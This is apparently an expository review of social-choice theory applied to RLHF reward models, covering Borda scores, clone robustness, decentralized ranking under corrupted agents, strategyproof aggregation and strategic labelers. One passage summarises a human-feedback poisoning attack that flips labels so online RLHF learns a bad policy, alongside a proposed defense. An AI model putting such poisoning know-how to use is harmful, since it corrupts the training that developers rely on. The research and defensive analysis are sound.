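The theorem assumes that all pairs come up equally often. If some outputs appear more often than others, the relevant Borda score is the chance of beating an output drawn with those frequencies, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* defines it. Suppose A and B appear equally often in the example above. B has the higher score when C makes up a third of the sampled outputs, but A overtakes B once C's share falls below a quarter, so the developer can change the winner by generating fewer answers like C.

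Leaving out a pair altogether can have a larger effect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) shows this with the voting cycle from the first section, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. With all three pairs in the data, the scores are equal. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the fitted scores are 0.69, 0 and −0.69, and A wins. The model then predicts that A beats C 80 percent of the time, although A loses two thirds of those comparisons. Leaving out A against B instead makes B the winner, and leaving out B against C makes C the winner.

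Near-duplicates distort the scores in the same way. Language models often generate several answers that differ by only a few words. Suppose the data in the example with 60, 30 and 10 percent of voters contain three practically identical copies of A, and labelers split evenly between them. Each copy earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 points per voter, while B earns 3 × 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.1, so A now wins even though no labeler has changed their mind.

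Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of an output hardly changes any score. They prove that the standard fit is not robust in this sense. Their remedy gives less weight to outputs that resemble many others, and the fitted scores then match weighted win rates instead of ordinary ones. If the three copies of A share the weight of one output, the original scores return and B wins again. B does not win by majority or by mean utility in this example, so protection against clones is a separate matter from whether the Borda count is a good rule.

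The test of the method used answers to a single prompt, with language models as the labelers. Adding near-copies changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. The method needs a measure of similarity between answers, and the choice of measure matters because two answers may differ by one word, such as "not", and mean opposite things.

### Outputs that look alike to the model

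A real reward model calculates scores from features that a language model extracts from the text. Outputs with identical features get identical scores, so the condition on win totals holds for each group of such outputs but not necessarily for each output. If the score can be any function of the features, the model ranks the groups by their average Borda count. An excellent answer with the same features as many poor ones will therefore score badly.

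Dong and colleagues measure how much worse a reward model predicts labelers' choices than a perfect predictor would. They split this loss into one part that comes from treating different outputs as the same, which richer features reduce, and another that comes from fitting the remaining win rates to a single scale. In a cycle like the one above, A should score 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. That would put A 1.39 above C, but most labelers prefer C to A. Richer features can reveal more such cycles and so increase the second part of the loss.

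In experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with a medium number of features. Adding features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because a model can ignore them. The higher loss with more features must therefore come from limited data, imperfect training or the bounds that the theorem places on the scores.

### Following the majorities instead

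A developer who dislikes the Borda count can apply a different rule to the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pairwise win rates are enough to compute Copeland's method, introduced in the previous section. But among rules that award points by place, the Borda count is the only one that win rates determine. Plurality, for example, depends on how many labelers rank each output first. In one electorate the two ballots are B > A > C and C > A > B, and in another they are A > B > C and C > B > A. Every pair is tied in both electorates, but A is ranked first only in the second.

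The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues changes one step of the usual training. It picks the scores that order the largest number of compared pairs as the labelers did, rather than the scores that make the observed choices most probable. When every pair is equally common, this is equivalent to Kemeny's rule from the previous section. In the example with 60, 30 and 10 percent, it puts A first.

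Aouad and colleagues prove that the sign estimator recovers the order of mean utilities if voters' utilities are distributed symmetrically around the mean. The majority and the mean then favor the same option in every pair. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, since a few users gain far more from the information about the grant than the others lose. With only two options, the sign estimator and the standard fit both follow the majority of choices, so both leave the information out. For the same reason, the sign estimator doesn't solve the problem in the example Aouad and colleagues use to criticize the standard method, in which 70 percent of users slightly prefer one option and 30 percent strongly prefer the other.

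In a simulation where language models imitated real survey respondents, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the fitted and the mean preference vector from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's mean preferences fell from 12 to 8 percent of pairs. The method is easy to adopt, but the guaranteed bound on its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as many comparisons. It also relies on pairwise majorities, which Kahng and colleagues showed can be fragile when predictions are noisy.

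### Sharing out the probability

All these rules still pick a winner, so a group with 51 percent of the labelers can decide every answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the language model to produce each output about as often as labelers rank it first. Comparisons don't reveal how often that is, but they do set an upper limit. An output's share of first places can't exceed its lowest win rate against any rival, because everyone who ranks it first also prefers it to every rival. Kim and colleagues make each output's probability proportional to this limit.

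In the running example, the limits are 60 percent for A, 40 for B and 10 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 110 percent, gives estimated probabilities of 55, 36 and 9 percent. These are close to the true shares of first places, which are 60, 30 and 10 percent. The estimate can be much worse when there are many outputs and no clear favorites, because the limits may then add up to far more than 100 percent.

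Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some representation and always choose a Condorcet winner. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, viewers preferred the standard method's pick to a random film 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the proportional rule's pick. When a small language model answered questions about favorite colors, the standard method's answers were preferred to the original model's 86 percent of the time, and the proportional rule's answers 62 percent. On a more realistic set of instructions, the proportional rule and a standard method performed almost alike, partly because the researchers had to use GPT-4.1 to classify the answers.

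For the college chatbot, the proportional rule would include the Pell Grant in a random 20 percent of answers, so a low-income student who asked once would have the same one-in-five chance of hearing about it as a student who didn't need it. A reward model that also received the user's income could learn a different score for each group, and the chatbot could then mention the grant to the students who need it.

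## Borda rankings when some voters are corrupted

The developer of a reward model collects all the comparisons in one place, but phones, sensors or software agents on a peer-to-peer network may have no central place to collect them and can exchange messages only with their neighbors. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, show how such agents can still arrive at a Borda ranking, and test how many corrupted agents it takes to change the result.

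### Averages passed between neighbors

Each agent starts with its own ranking, written as a vector of positions. With options A, B and C, the ranking A, C, B becomes (1, 3, 2). At every step, two connected agents chosen at random replace their vectors with the average of the two. After enough exchanges, each agent sorts the options by the numbers in its own vector, lowest first.

Suppose four agents form a ring and start with (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). Agents 1 and 2 average to (1, 2.5, 2.5), and agents 3 and 4 average to (1.5, 2, 2.5). Agent 2 then averages with agent 3, and agent 4 with agent 1, so all four hold (1.25, 2.25, 2.5). This is the average of the original vectors, and it gives the ranking A, B, C.

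An exchange leaves the sum of the two vectors unchanged, so the overall average stays fixed while the agents' vectors move closer together. The Borda count suits this method because it is a mean. With m options, an option whose average position is p has m − p Borda points per voter. Copeland's method also works, but agents then have to average a table of pairwise preferences. For ten options, they send 45 numbers per message instead of 10.

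The agents don't need the exact average. If the closest two options are Δ apart in average position, any vector within a distance r = Δ/√2 of the average puts all the options in the right order. Le Caillec and colleagues prove that after t exchanges the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs per agent is at most

(m(m − 1)/2) · (V/r²) · e^(−λt/2),

where V is the average squared distance of the starting vectors from their mean, and λ is larger the better connected the network is. Each exchange multiplies the expected squared distance from the average by at most 1 − λ/2. An agent can be wrong only if its distance exceeds r, and the probability of that is at most the expected squared distance divided by r². Even then, it has at most all m(m − 1)/2 pairs in the wrong order.

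If all N agents are connected to each other, λ/2 is 1/(N − 1), so the bound falls by a factor of e every N − 1 exchanges. Close results take only a little longer, because halving Δ quadruples the bound and about 1.4N more exchanges bring it back down.

In a test with 250 agents and seven options, the agents needed about 8,060 exchanges on a grid before all of them had the right Borda ranking. They needed 1,880 on a small-world network, which is a ring with some links rewired at random. With Copeland's method, they needed 6,794 on the grid and 1,677 on the small-world network, so the network affected speed much more than the voting rule did. The exchanges give no privacy, because an agent's first message reveals its whole ranking.

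### A breakdown function for rankings

The ordinary breakdown point doesn't suit rankings, because they can't move arbitrarily far. Two rankings of m options differ on at most m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The share that causes any change at all would be a poor substitute, because it treats a swap of two nearly tied options like a complete reversal. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, therefore use a breakdown function:

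ε*(δ) = the smallest share of ballots whose replacement can change the result by at least δ pairs.

Suppose every honest voter in a Borda count ranks four options A, B, C, D. To swap A and B, colluders need more than 25 percent of the ballots, the 1/m threshold from earlier. To swap A with B and also C with D, they need more than a third of the ballots, with half of them reporting B, D, C, A and the other half D, B, A, C. To reverse the whole ranking, they need more than half of the ballots.

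Le Caillec and colleagues prove a general lower limit for this function. For the Borda count, it is r divided by twice the length of a position vector, √(1² + 2² + … + m²). With seven options and unanimous honest voters, the limit is 3 percent, but colluders need more than 14 percent. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. Replacing one of N ballots changes the gap between two average positions by at most 2(m − 1)/N, so to close a gap of Δ, colluders must make up at least Δ/(2(m − 1)) of the voters, or 8.3 percent in this example.

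### Reversed ballots on a network

The main contamination experiment had 3,000 agents on a small-world network and seven options. Honest agents drew their rankings from a Mallows model with φ = 0.6, which scatters rankings around one central ranking. The corrupted agents, between 1 and 45 percent of the total, all started with the central ranking reversed and then averaged with their neighbors like everyone else. For each share of corrupted agents, the researchers ran 1,000 trials of up to 20,000 exchanges each.

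Both rules withstood shares of corrupted agents well above their guaranteed limits of 1.6 percent for the Borda count and 1.4 percent for Copeland's method. After few exchanges, Copeland's ranking changed at lower shares of corrupted agents than the Borda ranking did, but at higher shares it had fewer pairs in the wrong order.

Smaller networks were more fragile. The table gives the lowest share of corrupted voters at which at least one trial had a pair in the wrong order after 7,500 exchanges.

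| Options | Borda, 100 agents | Borda, 250 | Borda, 500 | Copeland, 100 agents | Copeland, 250 | Copeland, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 6.5% | 12% | 1% | 6.5% | 10.2% |
| 7 | 1% | 4.7% | 12% | 1% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 10.2% | 1% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| 15 | 1% | 1% | 15.7% | 1% | 4.7% | 8.3% |

The lowest share of corrupted voters tested was 1 percent, and those voters probably had little effect on the entries at that level. With seven options and 100 honest voters, the Borda count puts the top two in the wrong order about 1.5 percent of the time by chance alone, so some of 1,000 trials would fail even without corruption.

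Reversed ballots are a rather weak attack on the Borda count, although the researchers describe them as the worst case. In a very large electorate with seven options and φ = 0.6, honest voters place the best option on average 0.53 positions above the second-best. A reversed ballot places the best option one position below the second-best, so 35 percent of ballots must be reversed to swap the two. A ballot that ranks the second-best option first and the best option last places them six positions apart, so just over 8 percent of ballots need to be of this kind.

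Under Copeland's method, a ballot counts as only one vote on any pair. Among honest voters, 62.5 percent prefer the higher of two neighbors in the central ranking, so attackers who make up less than 20 percent of all voters cannot overturn that majority. Copeland's method is therefore much more robust than the Borda count against colluders who target a single pair, though the experiment doesn't show this.

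Le Caillec and colleagues also tested stubborn agents, who influence their neighbors without taking part in the averaging, and report similar trends. Agents who never update their vectors should do far more damage in longer runs. Each exchange with a stubborn agent moves an honest agent's vector halfway toward the stubborn agent's, which stays fixed, so even one stubborn agent eventually brings a connected network to its own ranking. If 10 percent of 3,000 agents are stubborn and agents meet at random, the false ranking makes up roughly half of the honest agents' average after 20,000 exchanges.

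These corrupted agents all start from a valid ranking. The researchers suggest that the method also withstands agents who insert arbitrary numbers, because valid averages lie in a bounded region. For the Borda count, this is true only if agents check the vectors they receive. The final sorting step doesn't remove extreme values, so an entry of 1,000,000 distorts the result as it would any other mean. Agents can prevent this by rejecting numbers outside the range from 1 to m.

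### Kemeny's rule as a median

Kemeny's rule is to the Borda count roughly what the geometric median is to the mean. The Borda ranking comes from the average position vector, which minimizes the sum of squared distances to the ballots, while Kemeny's rule minimizes the total number of pairwise disagreements with them, without squaring. If more than half of the ballots are identical, Kemeny's rule returns that ranking, because a majority then agrees with its order for every pair of options. The geometric median likewise returns any point that more than half of the voters report, but the Borda count can return a different ranking from the majority's.

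Kemeny's ranking is hard to find. Ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings, and 20 have about 2.4 quintillion. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The Borda count needs only addition and sorting. Goibert and colleagues note that its ranking has at most five times as many disagreements with the ballots as Kemeny's.

Le Caillec and colleagues compared the rules on 100 ballots that ranked eight options, with φ = 0.5. They replaced 30 ballots with random rankings and counted how many of the 28 pairs each rule put in the wrong order. The average was 0.06 for Kemeny's rule, 0.07 for Copeland's method and 0.25 for the Borda count. Sorting options by their median position, a coordinate-wise median, had the highest average, 1.04, probably because median positions are nearly always whole numbers, so neighboring options often tie.

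With reversed ballots in place of random ones, they report 0.58 for Kemeny's rule, 0.59 for Copeland's method and 0.91 for the Borda count. The figure for Kemeny's rule doesn't fit the description of the test. With 70 honest ballots and 30 reversed ones, on average only about 47 of the 100 ballots put two neighbors in the right order, so Kemeny's rule would have to swap several pairs. The claim that Kemeny's rule is the most robust of these rules therefore rests on the test with random rankings.

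A procedure that takes little computation brings the Borda ranking closer to Kemeny's. It checks each pair of neighbors in the ranking, swaps them if a majority prefers the lower one, and repeats until no swaps remain. In the test with random rankings, this removed the Borda count's excess disagreements with the ballots. To use it in the network version, agents would have to exchange the larger table of pairwise preferences.

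### Treating near-ties as ties

Goibert and colleagues assume nothing about how honest voters rank the options, and in that setting Kemeny's rule can be fragile too. In one of their examples with four options, changing less than 5 percent of the ballots changes the order of more than half of the pairs. The weakness comes from close majorities, since a 51 percent majority for C over D flips when slightly more than 1 percent of voters switch.

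Their remedy, Downward Merge, starts from Kemeny's ranking and treats options as tied if the majorities between them are within a chosen tolerance of 50 percent. Suppose that Kemeny's ranking is A, B, C, D, and that 52 percent prefer B to C, 51 percent prefer C to D, and 70 percent prefer B to D. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the method ties C with D. With two points, it ties B with C instead, because it merges the most different pair that the tolerance allows. It can't tie B, C and D together until the tolerance reaches 20 points.

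In experiments with four options, the merged rankings were much harder to break than Kemeny's, both when the ballots were nearly split between two neighboring rankings and on randomly generated distributions. They fitted the ballots almost as well as Kemeny's. However, the researchers' measure of damage ignores attacks that only turn a tie into a strict order, such as a seller using fake reviews to get above an equally good rival.

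### Removing outlying ballots

A developer can also remove suspicious ballots before counting. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues, 2022) defines a ranking's depth as the largest possible distance between two rankings minus that ranking's average distance from the ballots. The deepest ranking is then the median, which is Kemeny's ranking if distance is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. The paper proposes removing the least deep ballots so that the majority preferences among the rest form no cycles.

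The same measure could protect a Borda count. Suppose 70 honest voters rank A, B, C, D and 30 colluders report B, C, D, A. B wins with 230 points to A's 210. The honest ranking differs from a ballot on 0.9 pairs on average, and the colluders' ranking differs on 2.1. The colluders' ballots are therefore the least deep, and A wins if the least deep 30 percent of ballots are removed.

Trimming works only if honest ballots cluster around one center. If the 30 voters were a sincere minority, trimming would remove their ballots too. Someone must also decide how many ballots to remove. Colluders can avoid removal by staying close to the honest rankings, though they then have less effect on the result.

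### Colluders among voters who share a central ranking

*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* formalizes the assumption of a common center. Honest ballots come from a Mallows model with an unknown central ranking and unknown noise φ. Up to 10 percent of voters may collude, and they may see every honest ballot before choosing their own. The goal is to recover the central ranking, with error measured as the straight-line distance between position vectors.

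For a share ε of colluders and enough voters, the proposed algorithm's error is at most a constant times

ε log(1/ε) / (1 − φ).

The number of options does not appear in this bound. But under the Borda count, 5 percent of voters can move an option's average position by about 5 places if there are 100 options and about 50 if there are 1,000.

The algorithm looks for directions in which the position vectors are more spread out than noise among honest voters would produce, since colluders who shift the average tend to create such a spread. But the expected spread depends on the central ranking, which is also unknown. The algorithm therefore alternates between estimating the central ranking and estimating the spread, using each estimate to improve the other.

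The theorem requires on the order of (m/ε)² voters, times logarithmic factors. For ten options and 5 percent colluders, that is 40,000 before those factors. A simpler method is often enough anyway. In a Mallows model, honest voters order neighbors correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ), so in a large electorate every pairwise majority survives as long as the colluders' share is below

(1 − φ)/2.

This is 20 percent for φ = 0.6 and 5 percent for φ = 0.9. The more elaborate algorithm is useful mainly for large electorates whose rankings are very noisy. Its guarantee does not apply if honest voters fall into two camps with different central rankings. Even when the guarantee applies, a small error can reverse the top two options.

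### Random swaps and hostile ballots

The Borda count looks better in experiments with random errors. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Winners*, studied 800 artificial elections, each with ten candidates and 100 voters. They generated the honest votes from several models, including completely random rankings, Mallows models, and models in which voters rank candidates by their distance on a map. They then swapped neighboring candidates on the ballots at random and recorded the share of all possible swaps at which the original winner's chance of winning fell below one half.

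For the Borda count, this share was most often 45 percent, at which point the ballots are close to random. For plurality voting, the shares were spread more evenly from low to high, so a few swaps were more likely to change the winner. A plurality winner has the most first places and can easily lose some, while a rival ranked second on many ballots gains a vote from a single swap on any of them. The winning margin did not predict the share well. Plurality winners with a ten-vote lead fell below one half at anywhere from 10 to 40 percent of possible swaps.

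Random swaps largely cancel in the Borda scores, as the prediction errors do at the food charity. Colluders' ballots don't cancel, and plurality can resist them better than the Borda count does. If every honest voter ranks the same candidate first, colluders need half of the votes to defeat that candidate under plurality. Under the Borda count with ten candidates, they need just over 10 percent if the honest voters also agree on second place.

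## Labelers who misreport to steer the trained model

The rules in the previous section withstand a limited share of corrupted ballots. But every labeler who cares how the trained model behaves has some reason to misreport, so a developer may prefer to remove the incentive. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask when this is possible and what the developer must give up to do it.

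In this model, each of k labelers has a preference vector with one weight for each feature of an answer, and scores an answer by the weighted sum of its features. Each labeler picks one answer from each of n pairs, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. A dishonest labeler chooses a false vector and answers every comparison as someone with that vector would. The developer wants to maximize average welfare, which is the average score that the labelers' true vectors give the trained model's answers. Each labeler wants to maximize the score given by their own true vector.

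Labelers can exaggerate a preference by answering more consistently. If two answers differ by 0.5 on some feature, a labeler who gives that feature a weight of 1 picks the higher answer 62 percent of the time, and one who gives it a weight of 10 does so 99 percent of the time.

### One labeler against ten

Suppose ten labelers have a weight of 1 on the first of three features, and an eleventh has a weight of 1 on the second. Nobody cares about the third. The model can give one of two answers:

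| | Features | True total score | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | (0.990, 0, 0) | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| Answer B | (0, 0.1, 0.995) | 0.10 | 9.95 |

The eleventh labeler reports (0, 0, 10), a strong preference for the feature nobody cares about. B now has the higher reported total, so a method that maximizes average welfare chooses it. The liar gains 0.1, and the true total falls by 99 percent. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the remaining share of welfare can be arbitrarily close to zero, because the liar will do this for any gain, however small.

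Their proof concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method from 2024 that fits a vector to each labeler's answers and maximizes the average, with an allowance for uncertainty. The attack works because the liar's vector is ten times as long as anyone else's. If the developer rescaled every vector to length 1, B's reported total would be only about 1, and the attack would fail. An ordinary reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons of A and B would also favor A, which would still win 66 percent of them. The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median of the reports are both (1, 0, 0), which also selects A.

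Protecting the worst-off labeler doesn't remove the incentive to lie either. MaxMin-RLHF, another 2024 method, maximizes the lowest score any labeler gives. Suppose two labelers have the vectors (1, 0) and (½, ½), and the possible answers have features (½, ½) and (¾, 0). The lowest score is ½ for the first answer and ⅜ for the second, so the method chooses the first. If the first labeler reports (1, −1) instead, the lowest score falls to 0 for the first answer and stays at ⅜ for the second, so the method chooses the second. This raises the first labeler's true score from ½ to ¾.

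### At most 1/k of the best welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is 1 percent for 100 labelers.

The proof turns a vote among four or more options into a training problem. Each option becomes an answer with its own feature. Each labeler has a weight of 1 on their first choice's feature, slightly less than 1 on their second choice's, and almost 0 on the rest. A strategyproof training method applied to this problem is also a strategyproof voting rule.

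Suppose the method always achieved more than 1/k of the best welfare. When all labelers have the same ranking, it would have to choose one of their top two options, because any other gives almost no welfare. So at most one option can never win, because if there were two, they could be everyone's top two. At least three options can therefore win, and a strong form of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem says that a strategyproof rule with three possible winners is a dictatorship. But if the dictator ranks A first and B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last, the method chooses A, which has a total score of about 1, while B has nearly k. The method then gets only about 1/k of the best welfare, which contradicts the assumption.

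The researchers extend the bound to randomized methods, but their proof of this step seems to have a gap. They take Gibbard's theorem on random rules to allow only dictators and rules with two possible winners, although the theorem allows any rule that depends on a single voter. For example, picking a labeler at random and flipping a coin between their two favorite options is strategyproof. In the proof's example, where the labelers have different first choices but the same second choice, this method achieves about half of the best possible welfare. Moving the shared option further down everyone's ranking would probably repair the proof.

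The bound describes the worst case, in which nobody else wants the dictator's favorite. It also depends on each answer having a separate feature, so the model can't provide more of one feature without giving up some of another.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust every feature independently within a fixed range. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the vector that makes a labeler's recorded answers most probable.

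1. Fit a preference vector to each labeler's answers separately.
2. Draw a region around each fitted vector that very probably contains the vector the labeler reported.
3. Take one vector from each region and compute their coordinate-wise median. Repeat this for every possible selection to get the set of all medians that the data allow.
4. Score each possible model behavior, or policy, by the median in this set that is worst for it.
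5. Choose the policy with the highest of these worst-case scores.

Suppose the features are detail and caution, each adjustable from −1 to 1, and every fitted weight could be off by 0.5 in either direction.

| | Detail | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Labeler 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Labeler 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Possible medians | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.2 to 0.8 |

The median for detail is positive throughout its range, so the method sets detail to 1. The median for caution may be positive or negative, so any setting other than 0 could score below zero, and the method leaves caution at 0.

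This behavior gives Labeler 2 a reason to exaggerate. If they answer as though their weight on caution were 1.5, the range of medians rises to between 1 and 2, and the method sets the weight to 1, which Labeler 2 truly prefers. The opportunity exists only because of estimation errors, so the method is only approximately strategyproof.

Exaggeration of this kind can lower average welfare if the median and the mean have opposite signs. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it can't, because it only protects the correct sign of a weight. Their argument holds if the median and the mean have the same sign. But if Labeler 3's weight on caution were −4, the mean would be −0.57 while the median stayed at 0.3. Labeler 2's exaggeration would then move caution from 0 to 1 and lower average welfare by 0.57.

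### A separate vote on each feature

When features can be adjusted independently, the best policy for a given weight vector maximizes features with positive weights and minimizes those with negative weights. With perfect estimates and an odd number of labelers, the method therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and no labeler can gain by misreporting.

The geometric median lacks this property even if the features are independent, because it lets labelers trade influence on one feature for influence on another. Take labelers X, Y and Z with vectors (−1, −2.5), (100, −0.5) and (−1, 1.5). The geometric median is about (0.15, −0.5), so the model maximizes the first feature and minimizes the second, and Z wants the opposite on both. If Z reports (0.8, 0.5) instead, the geometric median moves to that point. The model then maximizes both features, which gives Z what they want on the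 second and raises their true score from −2.5 to 0.5. The coordinate-wise median of the honest reports is (−1, −0.5), and Z can't change it to their advantage.

But the coordinate-wise median no longer protects against misreporting if the features are not independent. Suppose the model can give only the answers (½, ½) and (¾, 0), and the labelers' vectors are (0, 0.6), (2, 0.6) and (1, 0). The median is (1, 0.6), under which the first answer scores 0.8 and the second 0.75. The third labeler prefers the second answer and reports (2, 0). The median becomes (2, 0.6), and the second answer now scores 1.5 and the first 1.3. In the earlier section on voting with vectors, the coordinate-wise median was strategyproof because each voter wanted the median itself to be close to their own vector. Here the labelers care about the answer that the median selects, so they may gain by moving the median away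 from their own vector.

This is therefore a strong assumption. A developer can probably adjust the length and politeness of answers separately, but helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Labelers who disagree about how to balance those two have the strongest reason to misreport.

### How many labelers and how many comparisons

The most that a labeler can gain by misreporting is, with high probability, at most a constant times

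κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons per labeler, and δ the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient κ is large if the labeler's comparisons provide little information about some feature or combination of features. Labelers can't change κ by lying, because it depends only on which pairs they see. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound.

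However, the constant can be large because it contains a factor of about e^M, where M is the highest score an answer can get (for M = 5, the factor is about 150). When labelers are almost certain of their answers, it is hard to infer how strong their preferences are, so the fitted weights are imprecise.

The guarantee on average welfare has two parts. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the loss compared with the best policy is at most about

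√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the mean, and the second is the loss from estimation errors. More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second, and the two are equal when n = k³. That would take 1,000 comparisons from each of ten labelers, or a million from each of 100.

The factor k in the second term looks avoidable. The proof adds up the labelers' errors, but if no fitted weight on a feature is off by more than some amount, the median weight can't be off by more than that either. A bound based on this would depend on the number of features instead of the number of labelers.

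The first term has a more serious problem. The proof relies on a lemma that the median of the labelers' weights approaches the mean as labelers are added, for any distribution without heavy tails. The lemma holds for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. In the Pell Grant example from the section on reward models, the mean weight on information about the grant is 1.2, but the median is −1 however many users take part. The method would leave the information out and never approach the best policy.

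Kleine Buening and colleagues prove similar bounds for tasks with a series of decisions, but they ran no experiments. They leave nonlinear scores and restricted sets of policies to future work. Both matter for language models, whose reward models are large neural networks.

### When labelers can change only the direction of a choice

An August 2026 paper reaches a more favorable conclusion about ordinary RLHF. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that chooses between two answers at random, with the probabilities given by its fitted scores. They summarize its behavior by an impact vector,

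ψ = average over pairs of (P − ½) α,

where P is the probability that the model picks the first answer of a pair and α is the difference between the two answers' features. A labeler's welfare, compared with choosing by coin flip, is the weighted sum of the entries of ψ, using the labeler's own weights.

Fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons produces the same impact vector as a lottery that draws a random labeler for each pair and follows that person's choice. This equivalence is a version of the win-total matching that underlies the Borda theorem, and it assumes that users' requests produce the same mix of pairs as the training data.

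If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, each one has a fixed share of the vote on every pair. Voting for the worse answer can only lower that labeler's welfare, so the procedure is strategyproof. It is not strategyproof if labelers sometimes pick the answer they like less, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. An honest labeler with a score gap of 1 between two answers picks the better one 73 percent of the time. If one labeler among 100 picks it every time instead, the model's chance of giving that answer rises by 0.27 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating one's whole vector always benefits the labeler, and that the benefit grows with the exaggeration.

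The two papers are compatible because they allow different kinds of misreporting. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper, labelers can misstate how strong their preferences are, and strength has no influence once everyone answers with certainty. The misreporting that remains in the pooled procedure is mild. A labeler always picks the answer they prefer, which is honest by ordinary standards and counts as exaggeration only under the Bradley-Terry model. Labelers can do this without knowing what anyone else reports.

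Wojtowicz and colleagues bound the distance between the impact of ordinary RLHF and that of the strategyproof lottery. The distance is at most the average length of α times the average of e^(−m) over the labelers, where m is a labeler's smallest score gap on any pair. The bound is 0.7 percent of the average length of α if every labeler's smallest gap is 5, and 37 percent if it is 1. A single near-tie makes a labeler's term in the bound almost useless, although one pair has little effect on the actual distance.

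The result also depends on the model choosing at random. If developers train the model to give the highest-scoring of many answers, the Borda theorem applies, and a labeler may gain by burying a rival answer, which means ranking it below an answer the labeler thinks is worse. With a random choice on each pair, burying would make the model more likely to give the worse answer when it chooses between the two.

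The lottery also conflicts with maximizing total welfare. Suppose one labeler gains 100 from an answer and 99 others lose 1 each. The answer raises total welfare by 1, but the lottery selects it only 1 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare.

### Flipped labels

Most work on unreliable labels does not assume that labelers have a goal. Accidental errors are the easiest to handle. If each label flips with probability q, an answer's win rate changes from p to q + (1 − 2q)p. At a flip rate of 20 percent, a win rate of 60 percent falls to 56 percent. This formula applies to every answer, so the Borda order stays the same if q is below one half and there is enough data. Errors that are more common for some answers than for others can change the order.

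Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, present Hölder-DPO, which trains a model on comparisons and also detects wrong labels. They report that Anthropic's HH-RLHF data contains substantial noise, and that several training methods gave better results once they removed the suspected errors. Some of the removed labels may have come from a sincere minority or from strategic labelers.

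In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study a malicious attacker who chooses which labels to change so that the system learns a particular bad policy. The attacker acts while the system is still collecting feedback and tries to keep the attack cost low. They prove that their attack succeeds, and they propose a defense that is robust to any attacker whose attack cost stays within a given budget. Simulations agreed with their analysis.

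Assuming a limit on how much data can be corrupted is natural when an outsider tampers with it. The assumption fits strategic labelers less well, because all of them may exaggerate a little, and together they could exceed any limit. But a strategic labeler misreports only to gain from it, so an aggregation rule can deter them by removing the gain. That wouldn't deter an attacker who simply wants to do harm.

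### What real labelers do

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers misreport when it benefits them, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can benefit them, but neither paper observes people doing it. Paid labelers who will never use the model have little reason to misreport, while the volunteers who rate videos on Tournesol and the organizations that receive food from the Pittsburgh charity have a stake in the result.

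Other problems with labels are better documented. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioral research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, form preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and interpret the same question differently. They argue that these problems are common for the value judgments that matter most in training AI systems, and that developers should check what the labels measure before deciding how to combine them. A strategyproof rule does not help if labelers have no settled preference to misreport.

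Baharav and colleagues, in the study described earlier, applied the mean, the geometric median and the Borda count to the same data on real preferences from Moral Machine, kidney allocation and a food charity. Wojtowicz and colleagues used data on the same three subjects, plus 2,387 people's preferences among chatbot answers. They compared the mean of the preference vectors, ordinary RLHF and a lottery over labelers, but did not test a median. The lottery lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare on all four datasets, and less where majorities were larger. On the chatbot data, all three methods left some people worse off than if the model had chosen its answers by coin flip.

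Both studies assumed that the preferences in their data were honest. Wojtowicz and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could add the coordinate-wise median and the Borda count, have each simulated labeler search for the misreport that benefits them most, and measure how much welfare falls under each rule.
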